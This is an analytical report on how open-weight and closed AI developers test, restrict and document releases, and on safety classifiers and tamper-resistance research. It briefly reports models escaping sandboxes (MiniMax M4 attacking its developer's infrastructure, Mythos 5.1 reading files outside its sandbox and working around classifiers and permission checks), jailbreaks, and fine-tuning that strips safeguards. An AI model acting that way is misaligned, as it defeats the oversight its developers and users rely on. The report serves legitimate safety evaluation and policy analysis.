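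MiniMax's M4 is a strong model. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 47 points on its general index, the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro and 28 more than the previous flagship, M3. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis lists M4 as a closed model for now.

MiniMax's own tests found serious cyber abilities. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, summarises what the company reported:

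- M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly reported breaks.
- It found and patched many serious flaws in widely used kinds of open-source software, without relying on published reports of those flaws.
- It combined several flaws to escape from its sandbox (the isolated environment in which it was running), gain greater control over outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure.

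A cryptographic scheme can pass peer review without anyone using it, so the first result doesn't necessarily mean that M4 can break the encryption that protects people's messages. The third result is more worrying, and it led MiniMax to strengthen its own systems.

MiniMax reduced some of M4's cyber abilities in the public version. According to *MiniMax M4* (2026), from the product directory TrustList, a separate Cyber edition will go only to approved security research institutions. Ma describes the recipients as a limited set of institutions within China. MiniMax imposed the restrictions because of the test results, Antipov reports in *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* (2026).

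This puts M4 at level 4 for dangerous capability testing, because MiniMax found a danger, described it and changed what it released. The reduced abilities are better evidence of this than the delay, because a company has much less commercial reason to make its product worse at something than to delay the weights. Moonshot also launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service first, so a short wait can be an ordinary part of a launch.

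For safety frameworks, however, MiniMax is only at level 1. It restricted a model without having published a rule that required it, while DeepSeek has a detailed rule that it hasn't yet needed to use. MiniMax's action is better evidence about this release, but DeepSeek's policy is more useful to outsiders for predicting the next one.

It is also unclear how well MiniMax's restrictions will work once people can download the weights. Neither server filters nor trained refusals would last long, so the most durable method would be to leave the dangerous skills out of the weights. MiniMax trained specialist models in 28 subjects and then merged them, so it might be able to leave some specialist cyber training out of the public version. Even then, M4 would still be excellent at programming, and a skilled attacker could try to train it in the missing skills. The third-party evaluators could find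 out how much work this takes by retraining a copy themselves.

### Restricted access at closed developers

MiniMax's plan resembles Anthropic's restricted launch of Claude Mythos Preview. Both developers decided that some people should have the strongest cyber abilities before, or instead of, everyone else.

A closed developer can keep this arrangement going indefinitely. It can monitor approved users, remove any who misuse the model, and gradually admit more. It can also leave the same dangerous knowledge in the public model and block the worst requests with a filter. MiniMax can do all this only while M4 is a hosted model. Once it releases the public weights, the difference between the two editions will depend on how hard it is to restore what MiniMax removed, and any attacker with enough computing power can try to restore it in private.

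If MiniMax delivers the Cyber edition as weights that run on an institution's own computers, it would suit security researchers who handle secret material, but a single leak would make the edition permanently public. Keeping it on MiniMax's servers would be safer.

Who gets access also matters. M4 can find flaws in open-source software, which people all over the world write and use. If only Chinese institutions get the Cyber edition, foreign maintainers of that software won't be able to check their code with it. They would benefit only if those institutions or MiniMax told them about the flaws.

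### Releasing a model in stages

M4 is an example of staged release, in which a developer gives more people more control over a model step by step. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes openness as a gradient from models only the company can use to models anyone can download. A cautious developer could start with its own staff, let a few outside experts test the model, open a hosted service to the public, and finally publish the weights.

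In the early stages, outside experts can first look for dangerous abilities and start fixing the software flaws that the model finds. A service open to the public then shows the developer what large numbers of people try to do with the model, including misuse and jailbreaks that no tester thought of.

However, a developer learns little from a hosted service about what happens after someone retrains the model, because users of the service can't change the weights. To study this risk, which matters most when releasing the weights, the developer has to test modified copies itself or give selected evaluators secure access to the weights.

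Releasing in stages also helps only if the developer is free to stop. Z.ai came fairly close to this when it delayed the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks. On the day it launched the hosted service for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot announced a deadline for releasing the weights. A fixed date makes $q$ in the calculation above small, because a bad result would have to arrive quickly and be alarming enough for the company to break a public promise. MiniMax did better by making the release of the M4 weights conditional on its evaluations, although it clearly expects to pass, since it hopes to finish within weeks.

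DeepSeek's rule on staged release is weak. For an L2 model, DeepSeek must only "consider" a phased rollout, so it could discuss one in a single meeting and publish the weights the same day. A firmer rule would set a minimum period for offering the model on the hosted service before releasing the weights, and list the tests DeepSeek must finish in that period.

A theft of the weights would turn a staged release into a full one. DeepSeek's policy includes protection against theft and unauthorised release.

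### What a delay costs

The main objection to withholding weights is that it also delays useful work. Cybersecurity defenders can run an open model on their own machines, which matters when they are checking confidential code or a hospital's network. Other programmers can build safety tools around the model. DeepSeek's policy treats both as benefits to weigh against the danger of misuse. Researchers also need the weights to study a model's internal workings or retrain it, and outside testers such as CAISI need them to work without the developer watching.

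When a developer withholds a model's weights, businesses lose the ability to train it extensively on their private data. 爱范儿's *新王MiniMax M4突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) argues that companies need this training to turn a model into an expert on their own problems, because they soon reach the limits of better prompts and light fine-tuning. Smaller open models allow the training but may not be capable enough to benefit from it. For these companies, access to M4 through MiniMax's servers is a poor substitute for having its weights.

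These drawbacks matter, but a delay of a few weeks is worth accepting if the developer uses the time well. Most of the work can start on the hosted service or continue on an earlier open model. The developer can also give trusted defenders access first, so they don't wait as long as attackers do. In cybersecurity, even a short head start can help, because each extra week lets more people install security fixes before attackers can use the new model to exploit the flaws.

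Vetted access doesn't help everyone, though. Developers tend to approve large institutions they already know, and a volunteer who maintains important software may never hear of the programme. A fair version would let people apply, and it would include defenders in other countries.

The objection is much stronger when a developer withholds the weights indefinitely, as DeepSeek could with an L3 model. Foreign users would have to send their data to DeepSeek's servers or use an older model. Researchers would lose access to the models whose risks they most need to understand. A developer could let outside researchers examine and retrain the model on secure machines without taking a copy away. This would preserve much of the research value, but ordinary businesses and small security teams still couldn't run the model themselves.

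## Safety reporting when a model is released

Outsiders can judge a developer's decision to release a model only if the developer reports what it tested and found. Closed developers usually do this in a system card, a long document mostly about risks. Open-weight developers usually publish a model card, a web page that accompanies the download, and often a technical report on how they built the model.

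Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is an example of a closed developer's safety reporting. The two names refer to one model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards, and gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos. About 125 of the card's more than 200 pages cover safety.

| Subject | Pages | What Anthropic tested |
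|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research |
| Cyberattacks | 14 | building exploits, how well the safeguards hold |
| Harmful requests | 18 | child safety, self-harm, political bias, elections |
| Agents | 13 | malicious coding, influence campaigns, hijacking |
| Alignment | 49 | honesty, cheating in training, ability to evade monitoring |

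Another 40 pages cover the model's capabilities, and 27 cover its own welfare.

Anthropic connects some of these results to its release decision. It judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It therefore released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. The card also includes unfavorable results. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files elsewhere.

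A long system card can still be unclear. The June card for the previous version had 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review whose author admits to skipping parts of the card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version lists corrections made two days after publication, including to graphs that were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable".

Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019, and Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, later built them into its pages. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional and often thin. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, for example, opens with the model's size, architecture and features. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised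 a technical report with more on the architecture, training and evaluations. Such reports can be very detailed about performance. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) breaks down 527 comparisons with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on report writing alone.

### What to look for in a release report

Seven questions help to separate safety reporting from general documentation:

- Which version did the developer test? Anthropic states for each test whether it used Mythos 5.1, to show what the model can do, or Fable 5.1, to show what customers get. For an open-weight model, the answer should include the exact weights on offer and a copy retrained to be harmful.
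- Which risks did it test for? A report on bias and rude language can be thorough and still omit biological weapons.
- What were the methods, including the tools and the number of attempts the model had?
- What were the scores, and what did the developer compare them with?
- Which safeguards were on, and do they come with the download?
- Who tested the model from outside, and could they publish what they found?
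- Why did the developer think the results justified a release?

The last question is the easiest to leave out, since a table of scores can look complete without it.

### Safeguards that matter for downloads

Casper and colleagues checked what developers report about five safeguards that still make sense once people can download a model. They took the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October 2025 among those that had released a general-purpose text model that year, and read the documents for each one's most popular model family.

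| Safeguard | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Granite 3.3, Nemotron Nano, Phi-4, Qwen3 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | none |
| Testing copies that someone has tampered with | gpt-oss |
| Releasing in stages | none |
| Tracing where copies come from and how people changed them | none |

Of the 50 possible entries (ten families, five safeguards), 43 are "no mention". Six families mention training data, but the amount of detail varies a lot. IBM wrote a whole section on it for Granite 3.3, while Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Some of the other descriptions are about safety training late in the process, which users can undo more easily than they can fill a gap in what the model originally learned. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, LG's EXAONE Deep and the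 academic model LLaDA mention none of the five safeguards.

Casper and colleagues also looked at image and video models that people commonly use to make deepfakes. Only two, FLUX and Alibaba's Wan, had documents that mentioned choosing training data for safety, and none mentioned any of the other safeguards.

"No mention" doesn't mean that a developer did nothing. The review also deliberately leaves out ordinary safety tests, so a developer could publish pages of results on harmful answers and the review would not count them. DeepSeek published such results for R1 in *Nature*. The review is a good measure of how far developers had adapted their reporting to open weights, but not of how much they reported about safety in general.

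Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may not use these safeguards, may use them without writing about them, or may lack methods that work. The last explanation fits tamper resistance well, since it is still a hard research problem. It doesn't explain why only OpenAI reported tests of modified copies, which any company able to train a large model could run in some form. The cut-off came ten weeks after gpt-oss was released, too early to show whether others would follow OpenAI's example. But RAND's review, which ran until April 2026, found only one model family in 37 that met its full standard.

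### What ordinary model cards contain

Chae and colleagues did a broader survey, analysing the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these models, 498 had a card, 376 had what they counted as safety-specific content, and only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy. Alibaba has such a policy for Qwen but didn't mention it in the model cards, so a user who read only the card wouldn't know about it.

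The figure of 376 is probably much too high because the survey searched for keywords that are too broad. Its list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes any word beginning with "capabilit", and its list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability". A card that mentions a model's "coding capabilities" would therefore count as mentioning both weapons and security. These were the two most common categories, found in 256 and 288 cards.

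Even by this generous standard, 124 of the 500 models had no safety content, so their cards almost certainly contain nothing useful about dangerous capabilities.

Downloads didn't predict how many safety-related words a card contained. The identity of the developer mattered more: Meta's and Google's cards used many of the words and Qwen's used few. This suggests that users weren't rewarding better documentation with more downloads, so developers had little commercial reason to improve it. (The most popular models include old and small ones, so these results say less about the latest flagships.)

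Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" to fix these problems. On it, developers would list any other models that influenced the new one, for instance by generating its training data, because a model can inherit another's behaviors and weaknesses. They would also describe how they trained the model to be safe, how it responds to specific kinds of misuse, and what nobody has tested. For open-weight models, developers would test whether fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards, estimate how much effort that takes, and describe the most effective method. Anyone who retrained the model and published the result would have to write a new card, since the old one would no longer be reliable.

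This would be a big improvement for a business choosing a model, but would do less for someone worried about catastrophic misuse. The template has detailed checklists for medical advice, legal and financial advice, self-harm and child safety, but none for biological weapons, and it covers cyberattacks mainly through requests for malicious code. Safety benchmarks are optional, so a developer could complete every section without revealing whether its model helps people make weapons. The template also has no space for the developer to explain why it released the model.

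Another objection is that developers would fill in the card themselves and could choose what to reveal. Chae and colleagues accept this and suggest outside audits and checks by the sites that host models.

### Openness about weights and openness about risk

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a piece of information, such as the size of the training data, and a company gets a point if it discloses enough about it. The scores cover each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The project's website still presents this edition as current (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), and there appears to be no 2026 edition.

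The five companies with open-weight flagship models averaged about 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight with closed ones. Two open-weight companies, IBM and AI21 Labs, account for the whole lead. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three editions, and AI21 Labs scored 66. The median open-weight developer scored about 32, and the median closed developer scored about 37.

The gap between the companies is clearer by topic. This table shows the average share of indicators that each group met.

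| Topic | IBM and AI21 Labs | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta | Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, such as size and architecture | 88% | 75% | 6% |
| Where the training data came from | 96% | 22% | 21% |
| Risks | 80% | 13% | 45% |
| Safeguards in the model | 70% | 7% | 65% |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the three most influential open-weight developers in the Index, were very open about how their models worked but disclosed little about their risks. The four large closed developers did the reverse. Neither group revealed much about its training data.

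Only four of the 13 companies tested their flagship's risks before release and published the results with it. They were IBM and AI21 Labs, whose flagships have open weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI, whose flagships are closed. xAI also keeps its flagship closed, but it got no points for risks or safeguards, and its total score of 14 tied for the lowest.

Selling to businesses seems to explain the best scores better than releasing weights does. The top three companies, IBM, AI21 Labs and the closed developer Writer (which scored 72), all sell mainly to businesses. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask about them. Wan and colleagues also suggest that most companies say more about capabilities than risks because good benchmark scores attract customers, while a published risk could help someone sue.

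The Index has some weaknesses as evidence about open weights. It scored OpenAI for o3, not gpt-oss, which came out later. Its "risks" include bias and unreliability as well as weapons, so IBM's high score doesn't show that IBM tested for catastrophic misuse. The team compiled the information on Alibaba and DeepSeek itself because neither submitted a report, and companies that prepared their own reports generally scored higher. Zhipu didn't reply to the invitation, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Cohere and 01.AI declined, so several important open-weight developers have no score.

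The average score for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this doesn't prove that they became more secretive, because more than half of the 2025 indicators were new and Wan and colleagues made some of the old ones stricter.

### A closed and an open release side by side

The table compares Anthropic's September 2026 card with the public information on Alibaba's Qwen 3 to illustrate what these scores mean in practice. The Qwen column combines findings from Wan and colleagues with findings from Casper and colleagues. "Not adequate" means Alibaba disclosed too little to earn the Index's point.

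| What a reader would want to know | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks the developer considered | weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and others | not adequate |
| Results of risk tests at release | about 125 pages on safety | not adequate |
| Which safeguards it built in | described and tested | not adequate |
| How it made the training data safer | brief mention of filtering | one to three sentences |
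| Outside risk testers | METR and others | none named |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | yes | none published |

This comparison is fairer than a page count because Wan and colleagues searched Alibaba's websites, code repositories, model cards and papers in both English and Chinese. That matters because a developer may publish safety results separately from its main report, as OpenAI did with its worst-case study of gpt-oss. The models' ages don't explain much of the difference. The Index scored Anthropic's Claude 4 in the same round as Qwen 3, and Anthropic met 60% of the risk indicators and 80% of the safeguard indicators, while Alibaba met none of either.

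Newer Chinese releases have shown the same gap. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week after Anthropic's 319-page June card. Z.ai published no results on cyber capabilities, safeguards or hijacking, which fill about 40 pages of Anthropic's September card. For safety reporting, GLM-5.2 is at level 1 (promised) because of Z.ai's Seoul pledge. DeepSeek is at level 2 (written down) because of its new rules for model cards, and would answer several of the seven questions by following them. gpt-oss is at level 3 (carried out with results published).

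### Are the weights themselves a better kind of disclosure?

Defenders of open-weight developers could object that this comparison counts the wrong things. Anthropic writes hundreds of pages about its models but withholds basic facts about them. *Behold Mythos!* lists the number of parameters, the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed for the June versions. Open-weight developers usually publish at least the number of parameters and the architecture, and they also publish the model. Zhang describes a common defence of open release, that it lets more researchers audit a model and find its weaknesses together.

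Publishing the weights helps answer some safety questions, because outsiders can fill some gaps in a developer's reporting themselves, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2. Users of a closed service can't be sure that they are testing the same model as last month, and they have to take much of a system card on trust. Knowing a model's architecture also helps outsiders estimate what hardware an attacker would need. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. But publishing the weights also shifts the cost of safety testing to outsiders, and fewer independent researchers can afford to test a model that large.

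Even someone who studies the weights carefully can't learn from them what the developer knew before the release or why it went ahead, or get a list of the training data. Nvidia, which offers its own copy of Kimi K3, notes that Moonshot's model card doesn't disclose the datasets or how the company collected and labelled them. By the Index's measure, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were hardly more open about their data sources than the large closed developers.

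Outsiders also depend on the developer to report how a model behaved inside the company, because only the developer has those records. For example, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A researcher with the weights would have to run an enormous number of realistic tasks to find behavior that rare.

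*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting access to a model, its documentation and its measured behaviour separately, so that none is treated as a substitute for another. IBM shows that a developer can publish weights and also write about risk. It released Granite 3.3 for download, and it was the only company in the Index whose risk tests outsiders could rerun with the code and prompts provided. But IBM estimates that it spent only about \$10 million on the model, and it had much less reason to fear the test results than a developer whose open model is close to the frontier.

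## Safety classifiers and other safeguards for downloadable models

Readers of a release report on a downloadable model need to know whether the safeguards it describes will work on someone else's computer. An open-weight developer can publish a safety classifier for others to run alongside the model, or build protection into the weights. Developers have published many good classifiers, but built-in protection that survives retraining is much rarer, partly because nobody yet knows how to make it reliable.

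### How Llama Guard works

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. Businesses could already filter a chatbot with moderation tools designed for online comments, but *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) explains why these were a poor fit. The tools didn't distinguish between a user who asks for something harmful and a chatbot that provides it. Their rules were fixed, and customers couldn't retrain the tools because they could use them only through the provider's API.

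Llama Guard is a copy of the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights, that Meta trained to do one job. Its input has four parts:

- a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what each one allows and forbids
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's
- the conversation
- the format for the answer

The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed in the unsafe case by the codes of the categories that the conversation violates. A language model chooses each word by assigning probabilities to all the candidates, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first word also serves as a score. Operators can choose the score above which they block a message. For example, a limit of 0.5 would block a message that scores 0.7, but a limit of 0.8 would let it through.

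The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Operators can replace it with their own because Meta trained the model to apply the list it is given. In some training examples, Meta deleted the category that a message violated and changed the correct answer to "safe".

Meta used only 13,997 labelled pairs of prompts and responses, and kept a quarter of them for testing. It took the prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had published, generated responses with one of its own models, and had its red team label both. The category for illegal weapons, which included biological and chemical weapons, had 166 prompts.

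Inan and colleagues scored classifiers on precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of harmful messages flagged. Their measure combines the two across all possible cutoffs for flagging a message, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation tool 0.764, but Meta had trained Llama Guard on the same kind of data, so the results on OpenAI's public test set are more informative. On that set, Llama Guard scored 0.847, almost level with OpenAI's tool at 0.856, and reached 0.872 when the testers added a few examples to its instructions. Meta had trained Llama Guard only on English examples and didn't promise that it would work in other languages.

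Later versions of Llama Guard cover more kinds of content. Llama Guard 2 used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, according to OpenRouter's *LlamaGuard 2 8B*. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* describes a version that works in eight languages and can check a model's use of search and code tools. It follows a standard list of 14 hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium, according to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard*. Meta also made a version of Llama Guard 3 that accepts images, and Llama Guard 4 handles text and images in one model. SecurityWeek reports that Meta released Llama Guard 4 together with LlamaFirewall, which coordinates several protective tools, and a new version of Prompt Guard. Prompt Guard is a small classifier that detects jailbreaks and hidden instructions meant to hijack a model.

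### Other companies' classifiers

Nvidia and Google followed in 2024. Nvidia made its Aegis-Guard models by training Llama Guard further and expanding the list to 13 categories, according to *SafetyAnalyst* (2024). Google built ShieldGemma on its own Gemma 2 models, in three sizes, to cover four kinds of harm. IBM publishes the Granite Guardian series.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is a safety classifier that supports 119 languages and dialects. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how the team trained it on 1.19 million examples and gave it a third label, "controversial", for content that some operators would allow and others wouldn't. To find such content, the team trained strict and lenient classifiers and looked for cases where the classifiers disagreed. Operators can decide whether to block content labeled controversial.

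One version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer while the chatbot is writing it, whereas most other classifiers have to wait until the answer is finished. In about 86% of the 813 answers in one test, its first warning came in the sentence where human annotators thought the harm began. It was about two points less accurate overall than the version that reads complete answers.

Qwen3Guard also has a category for politically sensitive topics, which Alibaba defines as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. It has no separate category for biological weapons, which come under "violent" content along with all other weapons. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who notes that China's AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse.

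OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes. An operator gives it a written policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it answers. A gaming forum, for example, could use it to find posts about cheating. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it as an open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool the company uses on its own products.

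OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, did better than the models the company released in a test that required applying several policies at once and getting every label right. Safety Reasoner succeeded 52.2% of the time, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard 46.3% and the ordinary gpt-oss-120b 32.5%, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). On two public benchmarks, however, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard scored within two points of Safety Reasoner.

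Mistral's Shieldstral, from August 2026, is much smaller, with 3 billion weights. It turns every policy into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. The model produces a number for each answer, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, and the software converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety classifier trained on about 54.1 million examples. Many of these pair a harmful text with a question about a different harm. For example, a text about kidnapping might come with a question about physical violence, to which the correct answer is "no". This teaches the classifier to answer the question asked instead of flagging anything unpleasant. On a test of policies it hadn't seen in training, Shieldstral scored 91.3 out of 100.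 The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1, but it has almost seven times as many weights and writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. Shieldstral answers with a single word and fits on one 16-gigabyte graphics card, so a small business could afford to check every message with it.

### How well current classifiers perform

The table shows F1 scores from Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, scaled here from 0 to 100.

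| Test | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Qwen3Guard-8B | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts (WildGuardTest) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 84.4 | 74.3 | 46.0 |
| Real chatbot queries (ToxicChat) | 84.1 | 79.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 51.0 | 62.4 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 81.4 | 84.0 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 78.6 |
| Model answers (BeaverTails) | 85.0 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 83.3 | 69.8 | 54.0 |
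| Prompts in 28 languages (RTP-LX) | 70.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 | 86.1 | 43.9 | 36.7 |

The four newest classifiers have fairly similar scores on most of these tests, and each has weaknesses. Meta started the practice, but its Llama Guard 4 is now well behind them.

Mistral ran the comparison, and at least one of its choices put a rival at a disadvantage. It averaged the results of Qwen3Guard's strict and lenient settings, although an operator would pick the one that suited the job. In Alibaba's own tests on ToxicChat, the strict setting scored 68.9 and the lenient one 82.8, close to Shieldstral's 84.1. Alibaba's headline averages favor Qwen3Guard, because they use the better setting on each test. The two companies' scores for Llama Guard 4 differ by no more than 1.3 points on the five English prompt tests that both report, so the gap between Llama Guard 4 and the newer classifiers is probably real.

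These scores provide little evidence of how well the classifiers detect catastrophic misuse. Calvi and colleagues' test of unfamiliar policies has 52 detailed categories, only one of which is about weapons of mass destruction. An operator could write a biology policy for Shieldstral or gpt-oss-safeguard, but writing it well takes an expert. OpenAI also warns that on complex risks, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform one that reasons from a written policy.

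Choosing a classifier is hard even for ordinary harms. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety, notes that developers often struggle to find one with the right behaviour, speed and performance. It proposes a standard format for comparing classifiers.

### Which way the practice spread

Meta published Llama Guard almost two years before OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a comparable open classifier, so open-weight developers didn't simply copy safety classifiers from closed developers. Nvidia built directly on Meta's weights, and Google and Alibaba also had downloadable classifiers by the time OpenAI's came out.

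Closed developers still contributed a lot to Llama Guard. OpenAI was filtering content with its own moderation tool before Llama Guard existed, and Meta used Anthropic's data to train Llama Guard and OpenAI's test set to evaluate it. The idea of screening prompts and answers came partly from closed services, and Meta turned it into a model that anyone could download and adapt.

Meta, Google, Nvidia, Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral are at level 3 (carried out with results published) for safety classifiers. Mistral is the most surprising of the six, because its public record on safety frameworks is only at level 1 (promised). None of the ten rival classifiers that Mistral tested comes from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which make some of the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek has a risk control system, but it runs only on DeepSeek's own service.

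### Why an operator might switch a classifier off

Anyone who downloads a model can leave out the classifier, a step Casper and colleagues call trivial. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* states that Shieldstral has no hosted version, so its use depends entirely on the operator.

Even a well-meaning operator may do without one, because harmful requests are rare and false alarms are common. Suppose that a service receives a million requests and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The result is

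- $0.95 \times 100 = 95$ correct flags
- $0.01 \times 999{,}900 = 9{,}999$ false ones.

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags (about 0.94%) are correct. If the service blocks every flagged request, it blocks about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one.

In general, if a share $b$ of requests is harmful, and the classifier has recall $r$ and a false alarm rate $f$, its precision is

$$P=\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}.$$

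This problem doesn't show up on benchmarks because so much of their material is harmful. Almost half of the prompts in Meta's original Llama Guard data were harmful. On a test with $b=0.5$, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 99% and an F1 score of about 97, well above the average score of any classifier in Mistral's comparison. For half of its flags on the million real requests to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

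The operator can raise the threshold for blocking a request, which reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through. A better solution is to check flagged requests again. OpenAI does this for biology and self-harm, where a small, fast classifier picks out content that might be relevant and Safety Reasoner examines it more carefully. If the second check in the example were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, about 90 of the 95 harmful requests would remain flagged, along with 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the flags would be correct. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because when one classifier mistakes a harmless question for a dangerous one, another is likely to make the same mistake.

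A business that downloads a model can copy this arrangement with Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, but it has to pay for it. It may decide that a few harmful answers would hurt it less than annoying thousands of customers, though a business that serves schoolchildren may well decide the opposite.

### Filters that users can't remove

False alarms are also a problem for closed developers, but their users can't respond by switching the filter off. OpenAI writes that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. Few people running a downloaded model would voluntarily use that much computing power on safety. A closed developer can also look at an account's history, where ten suspicious requests are much stronger evidence than one.

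These filters don't stop every attack. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a closed developer can fix its filter for every user at once, while Meta's improvements to Llama Guard only help operators who install the new version.

Downloadable classifiers are most useful where a responsible company runs an open-weight model for many people. A hosting company could screen all its customers' requests by default, without letting customers turn the filter off. Someone who wants help with a weapon can still run the model privately without the filter, which makes safeguards inside the weights more important. Guardrails can also help with problems other than misuse, as Concordia's shutdown tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed.

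### Training a model to resist modification

Alibaba's Qwen team used a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, so that the classifier's influence is built into the model's weights. Qwen3Guard judged the model's answers during training, and the model was rewarded for safe ones. When safety was the only goal, the model learned to refuse almost everything, so the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals. In the model's ordinary mode, without extended reasoning, the share of safe answers to a set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 64.7% to 98.1%, and the refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 5.3%. A second judge, a larger Qwen model, rated only 86.5% of the answers safe, up from 47.5%.

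Users can't omit this protection when they download the model, but they can remove it with further training. Researchers have therefore tried to make safe behaviour harder to remove, for example by simulating an attacker's retraining during training, or by disrupting the internal processing that leads to harmful answers.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such methods work. The team applied nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. Some modifications were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, to check for accidental damage. The team tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, because a defence may fail only when the attacker adjusts the method. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning,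 since a broken model isn't much use to an attacker.

Harmful answers received scores from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. After the most effective attack, all 21 models, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74. The main comparison covers models with up to 8 billion weights, so it isn't direct evidence about the largest models.

This result is much worse than many papers on individual defences had suggested. Hossain and colleagues point out that researchers often report that their own defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but even the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Researchers know which attacks they designed their defence to resist, and may not look very hard for others.

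Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make doing so too much trouble. That could still be worthwhile, because fewer people would remove a safeguard if it took weeks of expert work instead of an afternoon, although one of them could still publish the modified model.

The TamperBench results mainly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning, for example, how to make a dangerous virus, so that it can't give good instructions even if it complies.

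### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on filtering training data. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models were identical except that some were trained without most of the text related to biological threats.

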